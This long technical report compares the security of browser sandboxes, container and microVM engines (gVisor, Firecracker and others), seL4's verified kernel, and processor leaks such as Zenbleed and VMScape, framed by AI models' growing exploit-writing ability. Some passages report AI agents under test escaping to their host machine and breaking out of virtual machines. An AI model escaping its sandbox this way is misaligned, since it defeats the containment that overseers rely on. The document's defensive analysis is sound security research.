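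Astra had less help, as OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. With up to 64 agents working in parallel, it ran code outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites the exploit chain as part of the evidence for rating the model's cybersecurity abilities "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale.

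GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at the same kind of task two months earlier. OpenAI said the model had searched broadly enough, and blamed the failure on its poor judgment about which flaws to pursue and how to develop them. The sandbox had presumably changed little in that time, so the better model probably explains most of the difference.

XBOW's chain took six days, according to *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026). Google has fixed all three flaws. The $250,000 in the headline matches the top reward in Google's 2024 scheme. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) is the source of the Claude result in the table, and reports that Claude also built chains against Safari, Windows and Linux in controlled tests.

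### Which defenses held

The layers slowed the models down. Mythos Preview needed four flaws where one would have been enough in a browser without sandboxes, and Astra needed 12 more hours against the full set of protections. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, some with previously unknown browser flaws, but never broke a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own test may have succeeded because it used a different target or more computing time.

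Mozilla's stated goal had been to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Six days of work with a public model costs far less than that. Carlini and colleagues expect defenses that only make an attack tedious to lose the most value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect defenses that block a step outright to keep more of it.

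Firefox provides an example of the second kind. Researchers had repeatedly escaped its sandbox by altering the templates from which JavaScript objects in the parent process inherit. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default, which removed the whole class of flaws, including any that nobody had yet found. Mozilla later found many attempts at this type of escape in the logs of its AI searches, and all of them had failed.

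A repaired flaw also remains useful to attackers until users install the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built exploits that ran code for eight of them. Many desktop apps contain their own copy of Chromium and update it late. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes how a researcher used Claude Opus to attack the chat app Discord, whose copy was nine major versions behind. Making the app start another program took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of human help. A chain of V8 flaws alone could not do that from a properly restricted renderer, so the renderer in this part of the app was presumably not properly restricted.

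## Sandboxes built to expose little code

Browser developers write the code that runs in a renderer, so they can forbid the system calls it does not need. A cloud sandbox has to run whatever program a customer or an AI agent supplies, and many of these programs need a complete Linux system. Two open-source projects, gVisor and Firecracker, provide one while keeping most of the host's kernel out of the program's reach. gVisor handles the program's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process, while Firecracker runs the program in a microVM.

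### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes start containers with the program runc by default. gVisor's developers point out that the host's kernel both handles a container's system calls and enforces any filter on them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to gain control of their host machine.

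gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between the untrusted code and the host's kernel. A system call then takes four steps:

1. The untrusted program makes the call, and gVisor diverts it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry handles the call with its own code for memory, files and networking.
3. If the Sentry needs something from the host, such as the contents of a file, it makes a host system call of its own and chooses the arguments.
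4. The Sentry returns the result to the program.

According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a program's system calls directly to the host. It also omits many specialized Linux features. In its strictest configuration, it cannot open files or create network sockets on the host, so a separate process opens files for it. To escape, an attacker would normally need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can use.

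gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) gives the example of a flaw in Linux's networking code. The exploit used the loopback interface, through which a machine sends packets to itself. gVisor's loopback interface stays inside the sandbox, so even if the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have taken over only the Sentry.

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, uses KVM and gives each guest an ordinary Linux kernel, which handles system calls from programs in the guest. The Firecracker process provides a few virtual devices, mainly a network card, a disk and a serial console. It omits the emulated sound cards, graphics cards, USB controllers and floppy drives that contained many of QEMU's flaws.

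A companion program called the jailer limits the damage if an attacker takes over the Firecracker process. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains that the jailer starts with full privileges, confines the process to one folder and limits its resources. It then drops its privileges and starts Firecracker.

Reimplementing Linux can break programs, because they depend on its smallest details. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, writing for gVisor (2026), describe running 74,379 programming tests in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.2% passed in gVisor and 86.8% in containers. After the engineers fixed the differences they found, 86.9% passed in gVisor. One bug had made a terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. The engineers still preferred gVisor to microVMs, partly because it can run inside a rented virtual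 machine, while a microVM needs a physical server.

### Five products on one server

In *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who list their affiliations as fellows.tech and orbitalab.dev, compared five products for running AI-written code. Their threat model covers a single operator who runs hostile code on their own trusted machines. It excludes attacks by one customer on another, leaks through processor hardware, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and exploits for unpublished flaws.

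They installed each product with its default settings on the same physical server and ran two small tasks 100 times each. One printed text and the other loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. During these runs they recorded which system calls each sandbox made to the host. They also read the filters that limit those calls and tried 14 known attack routes from inside each sandbox.

| Product | Engine | Different host calls, by task | Calls the filter allows | Attack routes reachable, of 14 |
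|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 33 and 41 | 84 | 5 |
| e2b | Firecracker | 13 and 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 22 and 25 | no filter | 11 |
| daytona | runc | 57 and 62 | no filter | 11 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 5 and 8 | not counted | 12 |

Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun, like Firecracker, are Rust programs that run microVMs. Cloud Hypervisor had a system-call filter on 32 of its 33 threads, but the study's tool could not read the list of permitted calls.

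Firecracker made the same 13 system calls to the host during both tasks, because the guest's kernel handled everything else. gVisor made more because the Sentry leaves more of its work to the host. In the container, the program's own calls went straight to the host's kernel.

The observed calls are only those made in normal operation. An attacker who took over Firecracker or the Sentry could make any call the filter allows, so the figures of 55 and 84 are a better guide to what that attacker could do next. But the filter does not stop an attacker from first exploiting flaws in Firecracker's own code.

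Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual filter and several other protections, so the missing filter is due to Daytona and not to runc. An ordinary Docker container would probably have better results.

### Which kernel the probes reached

The 14 attack routes are system calls, device files and settings that featured in past kernel exploits and container escapes. They include io_uring, BPF and user namespaces. A route counted as reachable if a request from inside the sandbox reached the relevant code, whether or not that code had a flaw.

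This test does not measure how exposed the host is. In a microVM, a program's system calls go to the guest's kernel, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov note when explaining their counts of host calls. All three microVM products reported a different kernel version from the host's. A reachable route in microsandbox therefore shows that the guest's kernel includes a certain feature. An attacker might use that feature to take over the guest, but would still need a flaw in libkrun, KVM or another part of the host to escape. In gVisor, the requests reached the Sentry's version of each feature. They reached the host's kernel only in daytona.

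e2b's guest kernel may lack some of the features, or its default user may lack the rights to use them. Either is a more likely explanation for e2b's fairly low score than Firecracker's strict filter, which is the explanation the paper gives. That filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host and has no effect on the requests a program makes to the guest's kernel.

The ranking is therefore unreliable. Microsandbox and daytona tie at 11 routes, although daytona's lead into the host's kernel and microsandbox's lead into a kernel the attacker may be allowed to control. Counting only direct routes into the host's kernel would put daytona last and leave the other four too close to zero to rank against each other.

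A program in an arrakis guest could open the device file for KVM, and the device returned real responses to three harmless queries. The responses presumably came from the guest's own copy of KVM. The result still matters to the host, because a virtual machine started there would depend on the host's nested virtualization, a feature that Januscape and Zapscape both exploited. The tests did not include an attempt to start a virtual machine this way.

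Another of their tests avoids the problem by comparing what a program reads inside the sandbox with the host's real values. In ten of the 28 checks, daytona revealed details of the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. gVisor did so in two, arrakis in one, and e2b and microsandbox in none. These details help an attacker identify the machine, but they are not ways to escape the sandbox.

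Copy Fail, the page-cache flaw of April 2026, provides a more realistic comparison. Daytona (2026) found that code inside its hosted sandboxes could reach the flaw and alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes on the same machine would read. The company saw no escape to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the flaw threatens a microVM only through the guest's kernel and largely does not affect gVisor.

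### Fixes that arrive late

The engines' developers usually publish a fix on the day they announce a flaw. They did so for 15 of runc's 16 announcements and for every Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor announcement. A same-day fix shows that they kept the flaw secret until the fix was ready, but not how long they took to write it. gVisor's developers release the fix first. For four recent flaws, they released it between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared.

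Users of a product must also wait for its makers to adopt new versions of its engine. As of May 2026, Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days. It had missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. Those fixes had been available for 90 days and 7 days. Microsandbox updated its engine every one to three months, and gVisor's users could always get the newest version.

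The authors also report that the self-hosted version of e2b had kept Firecracker 1.14.1 for 399 days, since April 2025. That can't be right, because AWS's January bulletin, *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), lists 1.14.1 as the version that fixes a newly announced flaw, and the authors say Firecracker's fixes come out on the day a flaw is announced. The real delay was probably four months at most. Version 1.14.1 did lack a fix from April 2026, which had been available for 44 days. Outsiders cannot see which version e2b's cloud service runs.

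Daytona, whose boundary was the weakest of the five, had all the latest runc fixes because its default installation gets runc from Docker. Operators who installed runc from Ubuntu's archive would have lacked fixes for three escapes announced in November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to its older version. The strength of a sandbox's design doesn't show how promptly it gets updates, so an operator has to check both.

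### Unmeasured engines

The five engines also differ in how much public fuzzing they receive. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs published for each engine between May 2024 and May 2026. They counted a flaw as an escape if it could plausibly allow one, even if nobody had published a working exploit.

| Engine | Public fuzzing | CVEs | Actual or potential escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | syzkaller, running continuously | 3 | 0 |
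| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 fuzzing programs, compiled but not run automatically | 2 | 1 |
| runc | 2 fuzzing programs on OSS-Fuzz | 4 | 4 |
| Firecracker | none | 2 | 2 |
| libkrun | none | 0 | 0 |

The authors leave libkrun out of their CVE ranking because its count of zero could mean that it has no flaws, that nobody has looked for them, or that its developers fixed them without an announcement. The first is improbable for 72,000 lines of code. Since libkrun also has no public fuzzer, they think it most likely that nobody has looked hard. They call its remaining flaws unmeasured and do not conclude that it is either safe or dangerous.

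Firecracker's history supports this caution. The study began with the belief that Firecracker had no published escape flaw and that its developers fuzzed it continuously. It found no fuzzer in the public code, only an option that makes it easier for outsiders to attach one, and two potential escape flaws had appeared within 11 weeks in early 2026. AWS may well fuzz Firecracker privately, so the table gives only the minimum fuzzing effort for each engine.

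A project also has to run its fuzzers. The most serious of the flaws in Cloud Hypervisor was in its virtual disk, which one of the 18 fuzzing programs covers. The project checked that this program compiled whenever the code changed, but did not run it. Someone auditing the code by hand for Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, found the flaw. Running the fuzzer might have found it earlier, but no one has tested that.

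gVisor's record is the best supported, because syzkaller tests it continuously and publishes the results. Researchers have also built G-Fuzz, a fuzzer that steers towards chosen parts of gVisor and was up to 131 times as fast as syzkaller at reaching them. But its developers often publish a CVE more than a year after the fix, so the count of three may be missing recent flaws. The records of the fixes for those three, and for Cloud Hypervisor's two, credit no fuzzer. That is weak evidence against fuzzing, since bugs that a fuzzer catches early may never get a CVE.

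### Flaws that memory-safe languages leave

The Linux kernel and QEMU are written mostly in C, while gVisor and runc use Go and the three microVM engines use Rust. Go and Rust prevent most accesses outside a buffer and most uses of freed memory, so they should rule out many of the flaws that fuzzers found in QEMU's virtual devices. Firecracker also has only about 85,000 lines of code in total, far fewer than QEMU's device code alone.

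The security company X41 audited rust-vmm, a set of Rust components for building hypervisors, and judged it "highly robust and secure" (X41 (2023)). But both languages let programmers switch off the protections by marking code "unsafe". gVisor's developers keep such code in separate, clearly named files so that reviewers can concentrate on it, and they allow no C code in the Sentry. Carlini and colleagues point out that a hypervisor can't avoid unsafe code, because it has to work directly with the guest's memory and the hardware.

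Memory errors therefore still occur. Cloud Hypervisor's disk flaw was a use of freed memory that, according to its developers, could lead to a full escape. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that a guest could trigger by changing a device's settings after the device had started. The flaw could crash Firecracker. It might also let an attacker run code on the host, but only under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. It affected only operators who had switched on an optional way of connecting devices, and AWS said none of its services were vulnerable.

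Anthropic reported that flaw to AWS. On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found an out-of-bounds write in a memory-safe hypervisor, which they did not name because the flaw was still unpatched. A malicious guest could easily have used it to crash the host's process, but the model failed to build a working escape. Mythos Preview had written full exploits for browsers and the Linux kernel, so its failure is some evidence that this hypervisor was a harder target. That evidence comes from only one flaw and one model, however, and later models are better at writing exploits.

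Other flaws involve opening the wrong file, which Rust's memory checks don't prevent. The January flaw in Firecracker was in the jailer, which could overwrite files elsewhere on the host because it followed a misleading link in the file system. An attacker first needed access to the jailer's folder, and AWS said its own services blocked that. antiTree describes a similar mistake that developers fixed later in 2026. On Arm processors, the jailer wrote to a file and changed its owner without checking that the path led to the intended file.

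Runc has had the most escapes of the five engines despite being written in Go. Thirteen of its 16 published flaws allowed an escape. The three announced in November 2025 all let an attacker bypass restrictions on writing to `/proc`, a set of special files that control the kernel. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an attacker could exploit them by starting a container with a specially chosen arrangement of folders. At least one involved a race, in which the attacker changes a path while runc is using it.

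gVisor's three recent CVEs were also logic errors. Two came from weak random numbers, which could reveal a machine's local network address, for instance. The third let a program gain extra rights inside the sandbox but not outside it. The only published escape from gVisor dates from 2018, when a gap in its system-call filter let an attacker rename files on the host. Fuzzing for crashes would probably have missed all of these.

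### Flaws in the host underneath

However carefully Firecracker's developers write their own code, a microVM still depends on KVM and on the parts of the host's kernel that serve its devices, all of which are written in C. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher taking part in a security contest, demonstrated the risk in October 2026 by reading the host's memory from inside a live sandbox at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026).

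*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) places the flaw in the host's networking code, though early reports blamed KVM. A guest sends each network packet with a note about its checksum, a number used to detect damage in transit. The host's kernel acted on this note after it had already checked the packet, which the guest could exploit. Yibelo also ran code with full rights on a host, but only in a laboratory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Researchers then used the flaw to break out of Firecracker, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

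PwnEscape reached the host through a network card, one of the few devices Firecracker keeps, because most customers need it. Removing the other devices could not have prevented the attack, and neither could writing Firecracker in Rust. The jailer gives little protection against this kind of flaw because it relies on the kernel to confine the Firecracker process, and the flaw is in that kernel.

Firecracker still seems to make attacks harder. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that it provided some containment in tests with AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, where ordinary virtual machines proved inadequate. Leaving nested virtualization on can undo some of that benefit. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers used another KVM flaw to read 127 GB of a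 DigitalOcean host's memory from a guest. That attack worked on AMD machines with nested virtualization on, which is the default in arrakis.

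## Verified kernels and flaws in the processor

Fuzzers and AI agents have found flaws in nearly every boundary described so far. The strongest exception is seL4, a microkernel (a very small kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary processes). In 2009 its developers completed a mathematical proof that its code does what a written specification requires, and they report no functional defects in the proved code since then.

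### What the seL4 proofs establish

The specification defines what each system call does but not how the kernel does it. The developers proved that for every step the kernel's C code takes, the specification allows a matching step, a relationship called refinement. Any property that holds for every behavior the specification allows therefore holds for the code.

Further proofs show that, under the specification, a program without permission cannot change another program's data (integrity), learn it (confidentiality) or interfere with that program's access to resources (availability). In some configurations, another proof extends the chain from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs.

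Unlike fuzzing, which tests a sample of inputs, these proofs cover every input. They rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows, and also logic errors that no sanitizer would report, because the integrity property forbids every unauthorized write, whatever its cause. A flaw like Copy Fail could still occur in a system built on seL4. Linux manages its page cache in the kernel, but on seL4 a file server running as an ordinary process would manage it, and the kernel's proofs do not cover that server.

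The security proofs also depend on how people configure the system. The integrity guarantee offers little protection if an operator gives two programs write access to each other's memory. The confidentiality guarantee holds between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, but not necessarily between threads in the same group.

The proofs cover only certain versions of the kernel. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with a later announcement by Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs.

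| Processor | Code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Can run guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

On RISC-V and x86, the first column excludes an optimized route for common messages between processes. The 64-bit Arm version of seL4 is the only one that has the security proofs and can run guests. Most cloud servers use multicore x86 processors, but seL4 has no security proofs or verified hypervisor mode on x86, and its multicore version is unverified on every processor.

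### What the proofs assume

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take several things for granted:

- Low-level code. About 340 lines of Arm assembly must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The kernel has roughly 8,700 lines of C.
- Hardware. The processor must behave as its formal model predicts, and the kernel must manage its caches correctly.
- Devices. A disk or network card that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs a proof of its own.
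- Virtual memory. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own memory accesses safe. The proof checker cannot tell whether they missed one.
- Timing. The confidentiality proof covers data that the kernel stores, but not what a program can learn by measuring how long something takes.

The compiler is on the list only where no proof covers the machine code. The proof checker could also contain a bug, but the developers consider this very unlikely and recommend worrying about the other assumptions first.

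### Where testers found the bugs

The seL4 project still runs hundreds of tests for every code change. Its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. They have also found bugs in unverified configurations, such as the multicore version and the x86 version that runs guests. The project itself reports zero defects in the proved code, but that count would not include cases where the code matches the specification but the specification is not what users need.

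Independent testers had a similar experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They spent about six processor-years testing it with a fuzzer called Csmith. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produced incorrect output code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols.

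Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. One of these let a client insert extra commands into a single request. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

The last two were in specifications. The team changed seven lines of a system called IronFleet to disable the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included ignoring duplicates. An application that relied on this behavior would get wrong results from a system with a valid proof.

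One of the 11 bugs involved a function that a tool had generated from proved code. The function crashed a server by running out of stack memory. Its logic was correct, but the proof relied on a wrong assumption because it had not considered how much memory the function would use.

The code where these bugs occurred is typically a few hundred lines per system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for those parts alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Proof therefore also makes fuzzing easier, because testers can concentrate on a small amount of code.

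### A specification as a test oracle

Google's pKVM is a hypervisor for Android phones that protects guests from the Android kernel and the kernel from guests. It has about 11,000 lines of code and no full proof. Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Android Shell*, wrote a complete specification of its main functions as an ordinary C program that runs alongside it during tests:

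1. When a request reaches pKVM, the added code records a simplified picture of its state, mainly which memory belongs to whom.
2. pKVM handles the request, and the code records the state again.
3. The specification calculates from the first picture what the second should be.
4. The code reports any difference.

When the Android kernel asks to share a page of memory with pKVM, one entry should change in each side's memory map if the kernel is the page's sole owner. Otherwise, the request should fail and leave both maps unchanged. If pKVM also mapped a neighboring page, sanitizers might not detect the error, but comparing the maps with the reference's expected result would reveal it. Intel's tests of KVM used an equally strong oracle, but Intel already had a simulator that produced the right answers, while the pKVM team had to write its own reference.

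The project found five bugs in pKVM, one of which would have let a malicious Android kernel erase memory. The team found four of the five while reading the code closely enough to write the specification. Running the specification exposed only the fifth, which could crash the hypervisor. Random tests, which made about 200,000 requests an hour, also exposed nine errors in the specification.

Sorting the bugs by location gives the following picture:

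| System | Proved code | Specification | Verification tools | Unproved code or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 since 2009 | 0 | not reported | not reported | some in every class |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| pKVM | has none | 9 | used none | 5 |

The nine errors in the pKVM specification did no harm because the team could correct them during testing. But a proof against the uncorrected specification would have either failed or proved the wrong property. That experts made this many errors in specifying a fairly small hypervisor suggests that people should test specifications before trusting them.

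### How a processor leaks across a correct boundary

The assumption that hardware works as described has repeatedly proved false. Processors are much faster than memory, so they don't wait at every branch in a program. They predict which path the program will take and start executing it, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

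But the cancelled work leaves some traces. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading from it. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, reads a secret byte beyond the table and gets the value 73. It then uses that value to choose which of 256 memory locations to load. When the check fails, the processor cancels both reads, but the contents of location 73 stay in the cache, the small, fast memory inside the processor. Someone who times access to all 256 locations will find that location 73 loads fastest, and so learn that the secret byte is 73.

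A processor can leak data even when the program's code is correct and the final result is right. Software specifications normally describe only final results, so proving that a program meets its specification does not rule out such a leak. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws made this kind of attack widely known in 2018.

### Zenbleed and VMScape

Tavis Ormandy of Google found one such flaw by fuzzing a processor. He explains in *Zenbleed* that he had to replace both code coverage, which usually guides the search, and crashes, which usually reveal bugs. Processors have no equivalent of code coverage, so he used their performance counters, which record internal events. A crash doesn't show that the processor is faulty, because crashing may be the correct response to a random program.

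He therefore ran each program twice, the second time with added instructions that made the processor finish each step before starting the next. The two versions should produce the same result at different speeds. He found Zenbleed when the two results differed.

The flaw resembles a use of freed memory, but in hardware. Some instructions clear half of a large register, and the processor then releases the storage behind that half. If the processor ran such an instruction because of a wrong prediction, it has to restore the register, but by then the storage may hold another program's data. An attacker could read passwords and encryption keys as other programs used them, even from a different virtual machine on the same processor core.

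VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, exploits the processor's predictions of where a program will jump next, which are based on past execution. A malicious guest can train the predictor so that QEMU, running on the host, briefly executes the wrong code and leaks its own memory. According to the abstract published by Semiconductor Engineering, the attack exposed disk encryption keys.

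Linux already had a defense against this type of attack, but applied it only when switching from one process to another. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that QEMU can run after a VM exit without such a switch, so the defense did not take effect.

| | Zenbleed | VMScape |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | Registers of programs on the same core | Memory of the host's QEMU process |
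| Speed | About 30 kb a second per core | 32 bytes a second |
| Affected processors | AMD Zen 2 | AMD Zen 1 to 5, several Intel generations, some Hygon models |
| Fix | New microcode from AMD | Linux clears the predictor before QEMU runs |

At 32 bytes a second, an attacker could copy a 256-bit key in one second after finding it, but would need more than a year to copy a gigabyte. VMScape is therefore more useful for stealing a particular secret than for copying a whole host. The Linux fix needs a further setting for complete protection on processors that run two threads per core. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defenses are enough for Intel processors and that Intel worked with Linux developers to apply them.

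Operators could fix both flaws without replacing hardware. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, installed AMD's microcode on all its potentially affected machines and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited Zenbleed. This offers limited reassurance, because Ormandy knew of no reliable way to detect an attack.

### Contracts and time protection

Manufacturers and kernel developers have mostly dealt with these leaks one at a time, and several of their fixes were incomplete. A more systematic approach begins with a hardware-software contract, a precise model of what a processor may leak. A contract might allow an attacker to learn which addresses a program uses, for example, but not the data stored there.

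*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) tested processors against such models. Its tool runs a random program several times with different secrets in the victim's memory. If the model predicts that an attacker could not tell two runs apart, but the cache measurements differ, the processor has leaked something it should not. Cache measurements vary by chance, so the tool compares many of them before reporting a leak.

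The team tested three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total. They found four new leaks, one of which exposed one virtual machine's cached memory to another. AMD issued four CVEs in response. The tool also rediscovered every known type of leak that could appear in their setup, and raised only two false alarms. The rediscoveries are good evidence that the method works, but passing its tests does not prove that a processor obeys a contract, just as fuzzing does not prove that a kernel is correct.

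The researchers behind seL4 want the kernel to control what programs can learn from timing, just as it controls their access to memory. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) calls this time protection. The kernel divides a shared cache between programs where it can. It clears whatever it cannot divide, such as the branch predictor, before switching to another program, and makes the switch take a fixed amount of time.

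Researchers are now adding time protection to the seL4 proofs, but a kernel can clear a processor's hidden state only if the processor provides a reliable way to do so. On an open-source RISC-V processor, researchers can add the missing instructions themselves. A team that included seL4's Gernot Heiser presented such work in 2021, according to Trustworthy Systems, his research group. Buyers of commercial processors depend on the manufacturer to add such instructions. Time protection also assumes that the rest of the processor works, so it would not by itself have prevented Zenbleed, a flaw that made processors return wrong data.

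### Why few systems have proofs

For a small kernel, proof achieves something that fuzzing cannot. It replaces an unknown number of flaws in thousands of lines of code with a list of assumptions that people can examine and test. The main obstacle has been the work involved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the original seL4 proof at about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of C. Applying that rate to other software gives a rough idea of the cost:

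| Software | Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| pKVM | 11,000 | 25 |
| Firecracker | 85,000 | 195 |
| Linux | 40 million | 92,000 |

Google spent about 30 person-years developing pKVM, so a proof would have nearly doubled the effort. The executable specification took about one person-year. The estimate for verifying Linux is probably far too low, because Klein, Andronick and colleagues designed seL4 to make verification tractable, and Linux's developers had no such aim.

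Changes to verified software require more proof work. Memarian and colleagues warn that keeping proofs up to date can be prohibitively expensive, and that developers get most of the benefit only when the whole proof is finished. Proofcraft completed the first proof for 64-bit Arm in 2024 and the confidentiality proof more than two years later. A cloud provider that changes its hypervisor every few weeks could not wait that long. Researchers verified a modified version of KVM, called SeKVM, in 2021, but the three KVM escapes of 2026 were in the ordinary version.

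AI is quickly making proofs easier to produce. In one study, GPT-4 proved 27% of a selection of seL4's theorems. Zhang and colleagues later trained a model small enough to run locally that proved 52% of a larger set. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining a language model with conventional proof tools scored up to 78% on another seL4 test. The proof checker rejects wrong attempts, so they do no damage. But these tests are easier than verifying a new kernel, because people had already chosen the theorems and written the underlying definitions.

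Larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz already tests these libraries.

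AI agents have also helped researchers verify a whole kernel, xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers multiple cores, which the seL4 proofs leave out, and devices that access memory directly, which the seL4 proofs assume are harmless. It exposed 11 bugs. xv6 is a teaching kernel and far simpler than Linux, but the result suggests that some gaps in seL4's proofs are due more to the human labor needed to fill them than to any limit on what can be proved.

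People still have to decide what to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof about the software behind the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to read those lines, because a small program checks them. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, three times the length of seL4's C code. If one of these lines permits something it should forbid, the checker will accept the proof anyway.

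## What the bugs found say about the bugs that remain

A fixed flaw no longer threatens anyone who has installed the update, so the thousands of flaws found in kernels, hypervisors and browsers matter for the future mainly as evidence about the flaws nobody has found yet. A large number of discoveries could mean that the software still has many flaws, or that most of them have been found and fixed.

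### The main searches compared

For each search, the last column of this table gives the highest of the five levels, from crash to escape, that has been publicly established for a new flaw found that way.

| Target | Code | Search method | Oracle | Yield | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, syzkaller | 40 million lines, partly reached | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Sanitizers, kernel warnings | More than 7,000 fixed bugs | Container escape |
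| Linux kernel, OpenAI's October run | 2.8 million lines | AI agents | A working exploit | 948 flaws | Full control of the machine |
| Virtual devices, mostly QEMU's | More than 400,000 lines in QEMU | Four device fuzzers | Crashes, failed assertions, sanitizers | 204 bugs, 29 of them memory corruption | Vulnerability |
| KVM's core | Size not reported | Intel's processor tests | Known correct results | 117 bugs, 6 of them security flaws | Vulnerability |
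| Firefox 150 | Size not reported | AI agents | Mostly AddressSanitizer | 271 vulnerabilities | Vulnerability |
| Firecracker | 85,000 lines | No public fuzzing | Varied | 2 potential escapes in two years | Vulnerability |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | Mathematical proof | A formal specification | No bugs in proved code since 2009 | None |

Only seL4's proved code has produced no flaws, and it is also the smallest program listed. In the other programs, the flaws found depend on the search methods as much as on the software. For example, Intel's tests could detect wrong results, and OpenAI's agents had picked code that an ordinary user can reach.

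The effect of code size on the number of bugs found is hard to separate from the effect of testing effort. OpenAI's agents found about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines of the Linux code they were given. Firecracker's two potential escapes are one per 42,500 lines, but Firecracker has had much less public testing. At the Linux rate, seL4's 8,700 lines would contain about three flaws. If seL4 had no proof of correctness, finding no flaws in a program that small would be only moderately good evidence that it is secure.

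### From yield to fragility

The number of flaws a search finds equals the number present multiplied by the share it detects. A search that finds 1,000 flaws could have found 90% of about 1,100 or 1% of 100,000, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Known attacks don't establish how dangerous the remaining bugs are either. By August 2026, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had more than two dozen Linux kernel entries, according to SecurityWeek, while the kernel gets thousands of CVEs a year. The gap may mean that most kernel flaws are useless to attackers, or it may exist because an attacker with one working flaw has little need of a second.

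A more useful measure is how the rate of finding bugs changes during a search. If the same search finds fewer and fewer bugs in unchanged code, the bugs it can reach are running out, and statisticians can estimate how close it is to finding them all.

### The chance that the next input finds something new

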